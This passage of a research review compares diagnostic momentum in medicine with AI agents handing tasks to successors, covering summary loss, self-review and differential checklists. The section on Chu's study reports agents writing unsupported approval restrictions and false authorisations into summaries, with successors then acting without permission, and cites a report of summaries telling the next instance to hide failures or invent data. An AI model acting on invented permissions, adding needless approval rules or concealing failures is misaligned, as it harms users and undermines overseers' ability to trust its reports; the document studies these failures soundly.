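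Liu attributes the loss to agents leaving out observations they don't yet understand. An agent might see a lamp blink shortly before its life ends, not know whether the lamp mattered, and omit it. A later agent that sees the other half of the pattern then has nothing to compare it with. The results fit this explanation. Scores in the chain fell by only 0.03 marks for worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but by about one mark for worlds it solved after the fourth life or never solved. A doctor who suspects heart failure could similarly omit a patient's weight loss because it means little under that diagnosis, though it might mean more to a doctor who later sees her medication list.

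Telling the writer how to organise the note didn't help. Liu asked gpt-6.1-sol to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open, similar to a doctor's differential diagnosis. On the same ten worlds, it scored 1.57 with the ledger and 1.65 with the ordinary request. With 600 characters, it scored 1.95 with the ledger and 2.48 with an ordinary note. Asking the agent to say which rules it had verified and to record what it couldn't explain didn't help either (3.49 against 3.83, both with 1,500 characters).

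These tests used one model and ten worlds, so the small differences mean little. But if a ledger had worked nearly as well as access to the record, that would have been clear even in tests this small.

More space did help. An ordinary note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, slightly higher than the 300-character note written from the record, but doubling that length added nothing. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for observations as well as conclusions. Summaries in working agents are often much longer than 300 characters, so they may lose less, but they also have far more to cover. Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work.

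This experiment is mainly about lost knowledge rather than hardened false beliefs. In the later notes by gpt-6.1-sol, about 44% of the facts about a world were missing and only 6% were wrong. The distinction matters because an agent may go looking for a rule it lacks but may never test a false rule it inherits. The next note repeated false statements 60% of the time and corrected them 16% of the time. But Liu graded only whether each fact was right, wrong or absent, not how firmly the agent stated it, so we can't tell whether guesses turned into certainties along the chain.

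### How a search query hides a close decision

Agents also hand over outputs that have no place to record doubt, such as a search query, a file name or a value in a data field. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that such messages hide how close a decision was. They use "confidence laundering" to describe an agent turning an uncertain choice into a neat, usable output, which the next component then relies on too heavily.

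Their argument doesn't depend on an experiment. Suppose an agent has to choose between three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. If it sends the first query in both cases, the search tool receives exactly the same text. Yet the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. The next component can check whether the query looks sensible, but the query doesn't show how uncertain the agent was.

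Omitting the agent's doubt from a query doesn't necessarily make the receiver overconfident, however. Suppose the two cases are equally common and the agent's probabilities are accurate. A receiver with this information would be 65.5% confident in every query, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second, but right on average. The receiver becomes overconfident only if it takes a well-formed query as a sign that the agent was sure. Likewise, a billing code that drops the word "probable" makes readers overconfident only if they take the code as a sign that the diagnosis was certain.

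The experiments by Shi and colleagues test something narrower than the argument. They used Qwen-1.5B, a very small language model, to answer questions with the help of web search. It answered each question 20 times, and if the answers varied a lot in meaning, the researchers labelled the model as uncertain about that question. They then tested how well a second component could predict this label from one of four handoffs:

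- the answer alone
- the answer with a numerical uncertainty score
- the answer with a description of the uncertainty in words
- the answer with data from the model's internal activity.

The internal data gave the best predictions. So the answer left out information about the model's uncertainty, and a score or a description restored only part of it.

The label shows whether the model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain, and such consistent mistakes matter most for momentum. Predicting a label is also different from acting on it. Shi and colleagues found that several models were less overconfident with an uncertainty signal than without one. But a signal that lowered confidence in every answer would also reduce overconfidence, so it matters whether the models stayed confident in sound answers.

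Passing on internal activity requires access to the first model's internals and a second model that can use them. Many systems will have to use words instead. Shi and colleagues accept that a written explanation or a score is useful when the doubt is simple. It would be simple in the search example, where the agent could write that it chose the first query but that two others were almost as good.

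### Rules that agents made up for their successors

A summary can also contain claims that were never true. Chu looked for false statements about permissions in the summaries that agents wrote at compaction. The agents worked on invented office and coding tasks, such as merging customer records or publishing a report, and a ledger hidden from them listed which actions needed approval and from whom. The successor saw only the summary, not the user's original request.

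Some summaries described an action as needing approval when it didn't (an unsupported restriction), and others described an action as approved when it wasn't (an unsupported authorisation). In one run, a colleague approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still recorded the renaming as approved.

Such claims were uncommon. On new tasks, the small models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b included unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, respectively, and unsupported authorisations in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two people who reread samples of those summaries found false claims more often than the AI readers did.

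To test whether the false sentences mattered, Chu restored the software to the moment of compaction and reran the successor four times with the original summary and four times with the false sentences replaced by harmless filler. In further runs, the successor received the full history instead of a summary. For authorisations, Chu counted the runs in which the successor did something it had no permission to do, and for restrictions, the runs in which it asked for confirmation.

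| False claim and set of tasks | Original summary | False sentences replaced | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, two sets combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Authorisation, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| Restriction, development tasks | 251 of 256 | 151 of 256 | 179 of 256 |
| Restriction, planned test on new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 | 51 of 148 |
| Restriction, follow-up test | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 | 55 of 156 |

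False approvals probably led successors to act without permission. Replacing other sentences in the same summaries made no difference (25 of 120), so editing alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. But Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results, and every case that improved came from gpt-oss-20b and just four types of task. The drop in the later set wasn't statistically significant.

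The evidence on restrictions is weaker. The large effect on the development tasks didn't reappear in the planned test, and the small effect in the follow-up disappears if either of two groups of cases is left out. On the new tasks, the agent had usually asked for approval to act on the wrong target, been refused, and then written in its summary that it needed approval. Deleting that sentence still left the successor without the name of the right target. When Chu rewrote the sentence to state the true permission, including the target, requests in the planned test fell from 126 of 148 to 43. So removing a false claim may not help much if the successor also lacks the fact that should replace it.

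On the development tasks, some restrictions seem to have begun as guesses and later been treated as fact, as diagnostic momentum requires. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had linked the action with approval, often as a guess. One agent wrote, "Before publishing, I might need approval". A summary from these tasks listed requesting approval as the next step, although the ledger allowed publishing without it. The evidence is only suggestive, because Chu traced the guesses by matching words after the experiment and nobody rated how certain each statement sounded.

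The system prompt, the standing instructions given to the agent, had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or in the user's request need approval. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. This is the firmest result in the study because Chu planned both tests in advance. The improvement came from preventing guesses about which actions need approval, not from changing the format of the summary.

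Larger models can also write bad instructions for their successors. In an OpenAI report cited by Chu, some summaries written during training told the next instance to hide failures or invent missing data. The rates were 2.15% for one model and 0.27% for another, and OpenAI says better grading lowered them in later training.

### A better form or the original record?

A better form helps when the writer knows something but might leave it out. I-PASS made doctors much more likely to say what should happen if a patient got worse, and they could use an extra line to list the diagnoses they hadn't ruled out. An agent could likewise name its second choice. A form does little for a writer who hasn't noticed that an observation matters, which is probably why Liu's ledger failed.

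In that situation, whoever writes the next summary needs the observations themselves. Liu recommends storing the record outside the agent's context window and giving it to the writer each time. This uses storage but takes up no room in the context window of the agent that continues the task. The writer still has to read the record, and while eight short lives fit into a context window, a week of programming may not. The writer would then have to search the record, and might look only where its working hypothesis suggests.

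Doctors already have the record but often lack the time to read it. The physician who discovered that "PE" had meant "physical examination" had to search through nearly a decade of notes. An incoming doctor may reassess a case, but only from the observations that reach her.

The contents of the record also matter. Liu's records included what the agents saw and did but none of their reasoning, so a successor received the evidence without anyone's opinion of it. A full history may pass on the opinion too. On Chu's development tasks, most of the false restrictions seem to have begun as guesses. Successors with the full history asked for confirmation in 179 of 256 runs, compared with 151 for those whose summary no longer contained the false sentences. Successors with the full history may have taken the guess from it, or made it again from the same vague instruction.

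A sensible compromise would be a short note that links each claim to the observation behind it, with the observations stored separately from any interpretation. In the heart-failure case, these links would have exposed the double counting in the problem list. Neither Liu nor Chu tested such notes. If the observations can't be stored, Liu's results favour a longer note over a more elaborate one.

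## Does pausing to reconsider correct a wrong diagnosis?

Pausing to reconsider sometimes corrects a wrong diagnosis, but no controlled trial has shown that it leads to better diagnoses for patients. Doctors become slightly more accurate when they reconsider difficult written cases, but medical students in one fairly large experiment did not. Language models that review their own answers correct some mistakes but also change some right answers to wrong ones, so a review can add more errors than it removes if most of the answers were already right.

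### How a time-out works

A diagnostic time-out begins with a trigger, an event that prompts clinicians to stop and think again. Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, recommend a pause when a patient enters or leaves intensive care, gets worse unexpectedly, doesn't respond to treatment or moves to another team, and before an invasive decision. The doctors then ask three questions:

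- Does the current diagnosis still explain how the patient is doing?
- Does any new evidence contradict it?
- Is there a dangerous alternative that they need to rule out now?

If the answers raise doubts, the doctors might order a test or consult a specialist. Réa-Neto and Vieira call such pauses promising but point out that no controlled trial has shown a benefit.

Hospitals and clinics have tried several versions of the diagnostic time-out, which differ mainly in who calls it and when. Huang, Kriegel and colleagues (*Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, 2018) alerted clinicians who were seeing an urgent-care patient for the second time in two weeks, and each clinician went through the pause alone. At a children's hospital, eight doctors chose patients for time-outs mostly by intuition and always included trainees in the discussion. Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues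 (*Diagnostic Reboot*, 2021) gave senior residents a pocket card to use when a patient's diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues (*Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication*, 2025) let bedside nurses call for a time-out and added prompts to their routine work.

With diagnostic momentum, it matters what triggers the pause. In the heart-failure case, the problem list recorded the likely diagnosis as confirmed by two tests, so a rule that waits until doctors feel uncertain might never have prompted a pause. A return visit or a nurse's worry can trigger one even when the doctors have no doubts.

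### Changed diagnoses and missing control groups

Another pilot in the table let hospital doctors choose from a set of aids: a quieter workspace, noise-cancelling headphones, breathing exercises, an app that suggests diagnoses and a checklist for a diagnostic pause.

| Pilot | Size | Comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, clinic | 135 alerts, 82 answered | None | New actions after 13% of alerts |
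| Eight children's doctors | 12 months of use | None | New actions in every case; initial diagnosis not confirmed in more than half |
| Walayat and colleagues, adult wards | 7 patients | 25 patients from the previous three months | New leading diagnosis in 86%, against 52% |
| Bowen and colleagues, children's ward | 13 time-outs in six months | None | More investigation after 46%; care escalated after two |
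| Bundle of aids, adult wards | 85 patients | 75 patients from an earlier period | More laboratory tests; no change in confidence or number of diagnoses listed |

Diagnoses often change as test results come back, symptoms develop and specialists visit, so a new diagnosis after a time-out might have happened anyway. The patients in these pilots were also especially likely to get a new diagnosis, because doctors had picked them out as puzzling or they had come back unwell.

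In Walayat and colleagues' study, residents who used the card dropped the leading diagnosis in 3 of 7 patients (43%). During the control period, doctors with no card dropped it in 13 of 25 patients (52%). Without that comparison, the first figure could have misleadingly suggested that the card had exposed many mistakes.

The card did better on the other measure, new leading diagnoses, with 6 of 7 patients against 13 of 25. But after adjustment for age and sex, the gap shrank to 59% against 53%, which was far from significant. Most of the changes were refinements, such as "pneumonia" to "aspiration pneumonia" or "sepsis" to "infectious pneumonia". The clearest reversal was a suspected transient ischaemic attack (a brief loss of blood flow to the brain) that turned out to be a psychogenic faint.

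Huang and colleagues also audited patients' charts six months later and found that the diagnosis differed from the initial one in 13% of cases. This could count for or against the pauses, because some clinicians may have corrected a diagnosis as a result of pausing, while others may have paused, kept the wrong diagnosis and discovered the mistake months later. Diagnoses changed at similar rates, 10% and 12%, at the two Swiss hospitals discussed earlier, which had no programme of pauses but treated very different patients.

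None of the pilots compared diagnostic accuracy with and without a pause. A diagnostic time-out only marginally improved the quality of the differential diagnosis for children with abdominal pain, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A diagnostic time-out to improve differential diagnosis in pediatric abdominal pain* (2021).

Clinicians also used the tools less than their designers had hoped. The pocket card took 21 minutes on average, and most of the residents surveyed said they had thought of using it but lacked the time. Doctors offered the bundle used its checklist on 39% of shifts, and none of its components on more than half of them. On the 48-bed children's ward, 28% of the 90 nurses surveyed (about 25) could think of at least one patient in the previous eight weeks who would have benefited from a time-out. In the following six months, nurses there called only 13. Some of the nurses surveyed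 may have had the same patient in mind, but they probably saw more reasons to pause than they acted on.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

Experiments with written cases avoid some of these problems because the researchers know the right answer. They have also led to a long dispute about why doctors get cases wrong. Thinking again should help a doctor who knows enough but reasons badly, but it should help much less if the doctor doesn't know the disease or can't tell it from similar ones.

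Sílvia Mamede, a researcher in Rotterdam and the best-known advocate of reflection, argues with her colleagues that physicians can reason wrongly even when they know enough to solve the problem. They test this by creating a bias and seeing whether reflection removes it. In Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, residents first judged whether given diagnoses were right, then diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year residents who answered quickly made errors consistent with availability bias, the tendency to think a disease more likely because it comes easily to mind. Reflecting on the case findings tended to counter the bias and improved accuracy in both first-year and second-year residents.

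A later experiment shows that such errors needn't come from missing knowledge. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents each read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases and diagnosed eight cases six hours later. Their diagnoses averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one. Each group's misleading cases were the other group's comparison cases, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the gap.

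Sandra Monteiro, Geoffrey Norman and their colleagues think missing knowledge explains more of the errors doctors make when no experiment is set up to mislead them. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors: Taking a Second Look is Not Enough*, they asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 cases, then let them revisit the cases and revise any diagnosis. This did little to improve the residents' diagnoses.

They also object to an earlier, more encouraging experiment because its researchers had induced most of the errors and chosen which cases the residents could revise. The objection also applies to the Wikipedia experiment, where the residents reflected only on the cases designed to mislead them, whereas a doctor on a ward doesn't know which cases are misleading.

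The bias has also been hard to reproduce. Staal, Alsma and colleagues used Mamede's method with 117 residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021) and found no significant effect. The residents were faster when they were right (115 seconds) than when they were wrong (129 seconds), which counts against the idea that errors come mainly from haste. Extra time may still help, though, because hard cases take longer and produce more errors, and residents might have made even more errors if they had rushed them.

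Reflection seems to help a little with difficult cases. In *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020), physicians diagnosed such cases and later returned to them, and their average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26. Some were told to look for evidence supporting their diagnosis, some for evidence against it, some for both, and some got no instructions, but the groups did not differ significantly.

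The average gain was equivalent to correcting about one in twenty of the wrong diagnoses, so most errors remained after the second look. That fits the missing-knowledge explanation better than the idea that physicians mainly need to slow down. Even the small gain may not come from removing a bias. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* notes that residents in an earlier study by Mamede's group may have benefited simply from having more time.

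The least favourable result comes from Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*. Their own earlier review of the literature had found guided reflection the most consistently successful of the methods it covered, with gains in five studies. They therefore randomly assigned 186 medical students either to write down their first impression of four cases or to follow a version of this procedure:

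1. Give the first diagnosis that comes to mind.
2. List the findings that support it and those that count against it.
3. Name alternative diagnoses.
4. List the findings for and against each alternative.
5. Rank all the diagnoses and choose a final one.

Students who gave only their first impression were right in 47% of cases. Those who had to name two alternatives were right in 42%, and those who had to name six were right in 41%, though these differences were not significant. Reflection corrected 30 wrong diagnoses but replaced 40 right ones with wrong ones. It also did not significantly change how confident the students were in their first idea.

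The right diagnosis appeared somewhere on the reflecting students' lists in about 70% of cases, but in more than a quarter of cases the student listed it and chose another. These students may not have known which findings set the disease apart. This kind of gap in knowledge is hard to distinguish from poor reasoning, and a pause may do little for either unless the doctor also looks something up.

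### The cost of reopening a diagnosis

Lambe and colleagues' figures show that a review can cost more than time. It is worth doing if

p · s · L > (1 − p) · f · H + c

where:

- p is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong
- s is the chance that the review repairs a wrong diagnosis
- L is the loss avoided by repairing it
- f is the chance that the review overturns a right diagnosis
- H is the harm done by overturning it
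- c is the cost of the review itself, such as 21 minutes of a resident's time.

Suppose a review corrects 30% of wrong diagnoses and overturns 5% of right ones, and L and H are both 100 units. The table gives the average result per patient before subtracting c.

| Chance the diagnosis is wrong | Gain from repairs | Loss from right diagnoses overturned | Net before c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.8 | 4.7 | −2.9 |
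| 10% | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 3.75 | +3.75 |
| 30% | 9.0 | 3.5 | +5.5 |

When L and H are equal, the review breaks even before costs at p = f / (s + f), which is about 14% here. According to the published review cited in the heart-failure case, 6% of admitting diagnoses are wrong. On these assumptions, a hospital that reopened every admitting diagnosis would make matters worse, even though the share of wrong diagnoses it corrected would be six times the share of right ones it overturned.

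Using a trigger, such as atypical symptoms, to decide which diagnoses to review can change the result. In the Bern study, the odds that a diagnosis would later change were three times as high when the emergency doctor thought the symptoms atypical. If 10% of diagnoses are wrong in patients with typical symptoms, tripling the odds means 25% are wrong in patients with atypical symptoms. Reviewing only the atypical patients would then bring a net gain of 3.75 units per patient, before subtracting the resources each review uses.

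Equal values for L and H may be too pessimistic for medicine. A doctor who begins to doubt a correct diagnosis often orders a test while continuing treatment, so the harm may be only a delay or an unnecessary scan. If H is 20 and everything else stays the same, a review gains 2.1 units even when only 10% of diagnoses are wrong. But a doctor who stops a needed treatment does much more harm.

The students in Lambe and colleagues' experiment had much worse rates. The published counts imply that reflection corrected roughly 14% of wrong diagnoses and reversed roughly 21% of right ones. If both kinds of change matter equally, reflection would do more good than harm only if more than about 60% of first impressions were wrong, and about 53% were. These are rough estimates because the counts don't fully account for the fall in accuracy. Among students asked for six alternatives, there were 14 corrections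 and 14 reversals, yet accuracy fell from 45% to 41%.

### Models that review their own answers

Researchers have measured the same two rates in language models by asking a model to answer a question and then reconsider with no new information. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) trace doubts about this kind of self-review to a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Those models are long out of date, and researchers now study when a review helps.

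In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 models whose weights anyone can download. Zhang's equation for the change in accuracy matches the inequality above when the stakes are equal and there is no cost. The table shows four of the results, from tests on yes-or-no reading questions and school mathematics problems.

| Model and task | Wrong at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers overturned | Change in accuracy |
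|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, mathematics | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |

The larger Llama model resembles the invented example with a 10% error rate. It corrected about a third of its mistakes but still lost accuracy, because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones and changed some of the right ones. The smaller Llama changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points because most of its first answers had been wrong.

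Reviewing every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pushing the models harder to change their answers produced more new mistakes than corrections. The physicians in *Think Twice* were less sensitive to their instructions.

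Self-review works much better when the model can check an answer step by step. Stav and colleagues tested five models on logic puzzles that required making a set of statements all true at once, which is hard to do but easy to check. Reviewing removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On expert-level exam questions, which offer no such check, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of just over one percentage point.

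The choice of review method can also help. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own answer. It corrected 41% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a review raises accuracy when more than about 16% of the initial answers are wrong.

Stronger models may gain less from reconsidering. They make fewer mistakes, which lowers p, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to repair, which lowers s. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow errors weaker models make.

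Models trained to reason at length reconsider their answers without being asked, but they rarely improve them. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight such models on mathematics problems. More than 90% of their reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Although this looks like confirmation bias, much of it may be harmless, since a model that is already right should keep its answer.

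An extra instruction to reflect may have been redundant in one test of a working agent. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), an agent set up and ran engineering simulations, and could repair its files if a run failed. It succeeded on 106 of 110 tasks whether or not it was told to reflect before running the simulation. The agent may have been reflecting anyway, as the paper suggests, but having only four failures also left very little room for improvement.

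### More rounds of review

Repeated review can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on where it starts. Suppose each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong. A model that starts at 70% accuracy reaches 75.5% after one round and 79% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%. Both approach 86%, where corrections equal new mistakes. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites work by Liu and Meng that models repeated self-revision with the same two kinds of rate. Real rates probably change from round to round, because models correct the easy mistakes first.

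Song Tae-Eun tested a second round of review on a more realistic task in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Working in the session where it had written the text, the model then looked for the errors. One review scored 27.1 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. With a second review in the same session, the score was 21.7. One review in a fresh session scored 28.6.

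The evidence that the second same-session review did harm is weak. Song tested the difference between one review and two on the first of three runs and found it was not significant. Song later excluded one run of single reviews because its records might not have been the model's raw output, and the remaining records can't be checked against the raw output either.

In Song's other experiment, reported in *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a reviewer read each text and wrote questions about it, another session answered them, and a new reviewer received the answers and looked for more errors. False positives (reported errors that matched no planted one) rose by 62%. Each step ran in a separate session, so this is evidence about repeated review but not about same-session review.

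False positives rose from 5.23 to 8.47 per text after the second round, while planted errors found rose from 2.64 to 3.03. F1 fell from 37.6 to 30.3. These scores aren't comparable with those from the other experiment, because Song changed how the program matched reports to errors. The second round itself added about nine false positives for each newly found error.

Song's explanation is that a reviewer asked for new errors is under pressure to report some even when few remain. The second reviewer's instructions were to focus on finding new errors, which may well have encouraged this. Some of the false positives may also have been real defects that nobody had planted.

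Whether the second round was a mistake depends on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms, which F1 doesn't measure. A programmer checking software for a hospital pump might gladly read nine false alarms to find one more fault, while an agent that automatically "fixed" all ten could do a lot of damage. In the inequality, a false positive adds to c if someone checks it and to f if someone acts on it.

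### Choosing when to look again

When Mamede's 2010 experiment appeared, the physicians Steven Pauker and John Wong wrote in an editorial that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical" (quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, 2010). They added that nobody knew how to tell when a useful shortcut had become a harmful bias.

A doctor's own doubt helps a little in recognizing a wrong diagnosis. In the 2021 experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But they wanted to consult other sources almost as often when right (59% of cases) as when wrong (68%), and residents who were more confident on average were hardly more accurate. Doubt would be an even less reliable prompt to reconsider a diagnosis that had gained momentum.

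Training doctors to reflect may not improve their diagnoses. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, general practice residents studied examples of reflection and explained the procedure on video. When they diagnosed new cases one to three weeks later, they considered no more contradictory findings than residents without the training and were no more accurate. The residents may already have been reflecting on difficult cases, but the result suggests that doctors need an outside prompt to pause and reconsider.

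Reasoning models are also bad at choosing when to reconsider. *First Try Matters* found that they reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. A separate program can sometimes choose better. Zhang trained programs to decide whether to ask a model for a revision, based on its first answer and signs of its confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. But for Qwen3-Coder on a causal reasoning task, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, while revising selectively left it at 56%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every program was tested on questions it hadn't seen in training.

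A good trigger for review has to pick out mistakes that review can fix, and some uncertain answers will still be wrong after a second attempt. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a signal in a model's internal activity predicted which errors the model could correct, whereas signals from its behaviour did not. No comparable signal is available for predicting which errors a doctor could correct.

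An agent's surroundings can also prompt it to reconsider, much as a return visit did in the clinic. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner could have received such a prompt after ten turns without a reply. It might still have carried on as before, as some other agents in Wang and colleagues' study did after acknowledging contrary evidence.

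## Do lists of alternatives help?

A list of possible diagnoses can help if it names a disease the doctor would otherwise have missed. Asking the doctor to think of alternatives, without naming any, has little measurable effect. A list can also make people more confident in a wrong diagnosis, a serious drawback for a remedy for diagnostic momentum. Developers have built AI agents that keep several hypotheses open, but there is little evidence so far that this improves their results.

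### General and differential checklists

A general checklist prompts doctors to examine their own reasoning, with questions such as "what else could it be?" A differential checklist lists the diseases that could explain a particular complaint, such as breathlessness. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed both kinds, along with a checklist of common pitfalls.

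Some general checklists address momentum directly. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* (Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning, 2016) presents one with questions about threats to life, other possible causes, the evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the influence of emotions and surroundings. The question about evidence is partly meant for doctors who have inherited a colleague's diagnosis. Experts judged the checklist relevant, but Chew and colleagues did not measure whether it made diagnoses more accurate.

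Doctors using a 2014 checklist ask whether a patient, nurse or other doctor suggested the diagnosis, and whether the patient came from a previous shift. If either answer is yes, they are meant to pause and consider what else it could be. The day team in the heart-failure case would have answered yes to both. Emergency physicians who tried a general checklist and lists for particular symptoms for two months changed the working diagnosis in about 10% of cases. Only anecdotes suggest that these changes prevented errors.

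Most controlled experiments on general checklists have found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. AHRQ describes a randomised trial of one called SLOW, which includes a prompt for doctors to consider what would follow if the opposite were true. It had no effect on accuracy in written cases.

### Lists with and without the answer

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) compared a general prompt with a differential checklist in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. They asked 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. Each case began with a 30-second video of an actor. Students could then open the results of up to 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds, before giving a diagnosis and rating their confidence in it from 10 to 100.

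Thirty students received no further instructions. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them at the end. The other 29 had the same task but also received a list of 17 diagnoses, with a warning that it might not include the right one. The list contained the right diagnosis in three of each student's six cases.

| Condition | Student wrote down the right diagnosis | Final diagnosis right | Average confidence | Tests opened | Time per case |
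|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Not recorded | 49% | 59 | 24.1 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt to list alternatives | 69% | 53% | 65 | 22.0 | 3 min 28 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 | 23.1 | 3 min 52 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 68 | 23.4 | 4 min 20 s |

Accuracy improved significantly only when the list contained the right diagnosis. The prompt's gain of four points and the incomplete list's loss of six could easily be due to chance. The prompt's weak result agrees with Lambe and colleagues' experiment, in which naming alternatives did not help students.

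Most of the list's benefit probably came from bringing the right disease to mind. Students with only the prompt wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases and chose it in 53%. Assuming they always chose from their notes, they chose the right diagnosis about 77% of the time once they had thought of it. With a list that contained the right diagnosis, students wrote it down in 89% of cases. If they had still chosen it 77% of the time after writing it down, their accuracy would have been about 68%, which accounts for roughly 70% of the gain over the prompt. The list didn't make students consider more diseases, since they wrote down between three and four on average in every group.

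Both kinds of list also raised students' confidence by about 10 points compared with no instructions, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and whether the student was right. A list without the correct diagnosis therefore made students surer of their diagnoses without making them more accurate. These students had opened about as many tests as the others, so they had no more information about the patient to justify their confidence.

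Neither list significantly changed how many tests the students opened or how relevant the tests were. But the tests were free, and students with no instructions already opened 24 of the 30, so a list could have prompted little more investigation. It might prompt more on a ward, where each test takes time and money.

Kämmer and colleagues question the overall value of checklists because no list can name every relevant disease, but by their own figures an incomplete list can still help. If a list contains the right diagnosis in a share q of cases, the expected accuracy is 0.75q + 0.43(1 − q). This exceeds the 0.49 for students with no instructions if q is above about 19%, and the 0.53 for the prompt if q is above about 31%. A reasonable list for a common complaint should include the right diagnosis much more often than that. An experienced doctor would gain less, because a list of common diseases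 may include nothing they haven't already considered.

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested lists of diagnoses that an AI system had generated for individual patients. Twenty-two physicians in Japan read 16 histories that the system had taken from real patients. They had two minutes per history to write up to three diagnoses. Half of the physicians also saw the system's ten leading diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

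| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing from the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All | 57.4% | 56.3% |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant, but the gain and the loss were in the same direction as in the Berlin experiment. In 15% of their answers, physicians with the list gave only wrong diagnoses that appeared on it.

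The overall result doesn't measure how useful such a list would be in a clinic, because Harada and colleagues chose the cases so that the list contained the right diagnosis in exactly half of them. At the rates in the table, a list would leave overall accuracy unchanged if it contained the right diagnosis in about 41% of cases. The histories date from 2019 and 2020, and a current AI system would probably name the right disease more often. A more lasting problem is that a list may be most likely to fail when the doctor most needs help, since physicians without the list also did much worse on the cases the system had missed.

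### Reading the list to real patients

*Diagnostic Time-Out*, a small randomised trial from the University of Iowa, tested differential checklists with real patients. Fourteen physicians in an emergency department and a same-day clinic saw 100 patients. Half of the physicians worked as usual. The other half examined the patient, stated a diagnosis and then read out a card listing an average of 22 possible causes of the complaint. This took 80 seconds on average, less than the two minutes planned. A month later, the researchers checked the diagnoses using patients' records and telephone calls.

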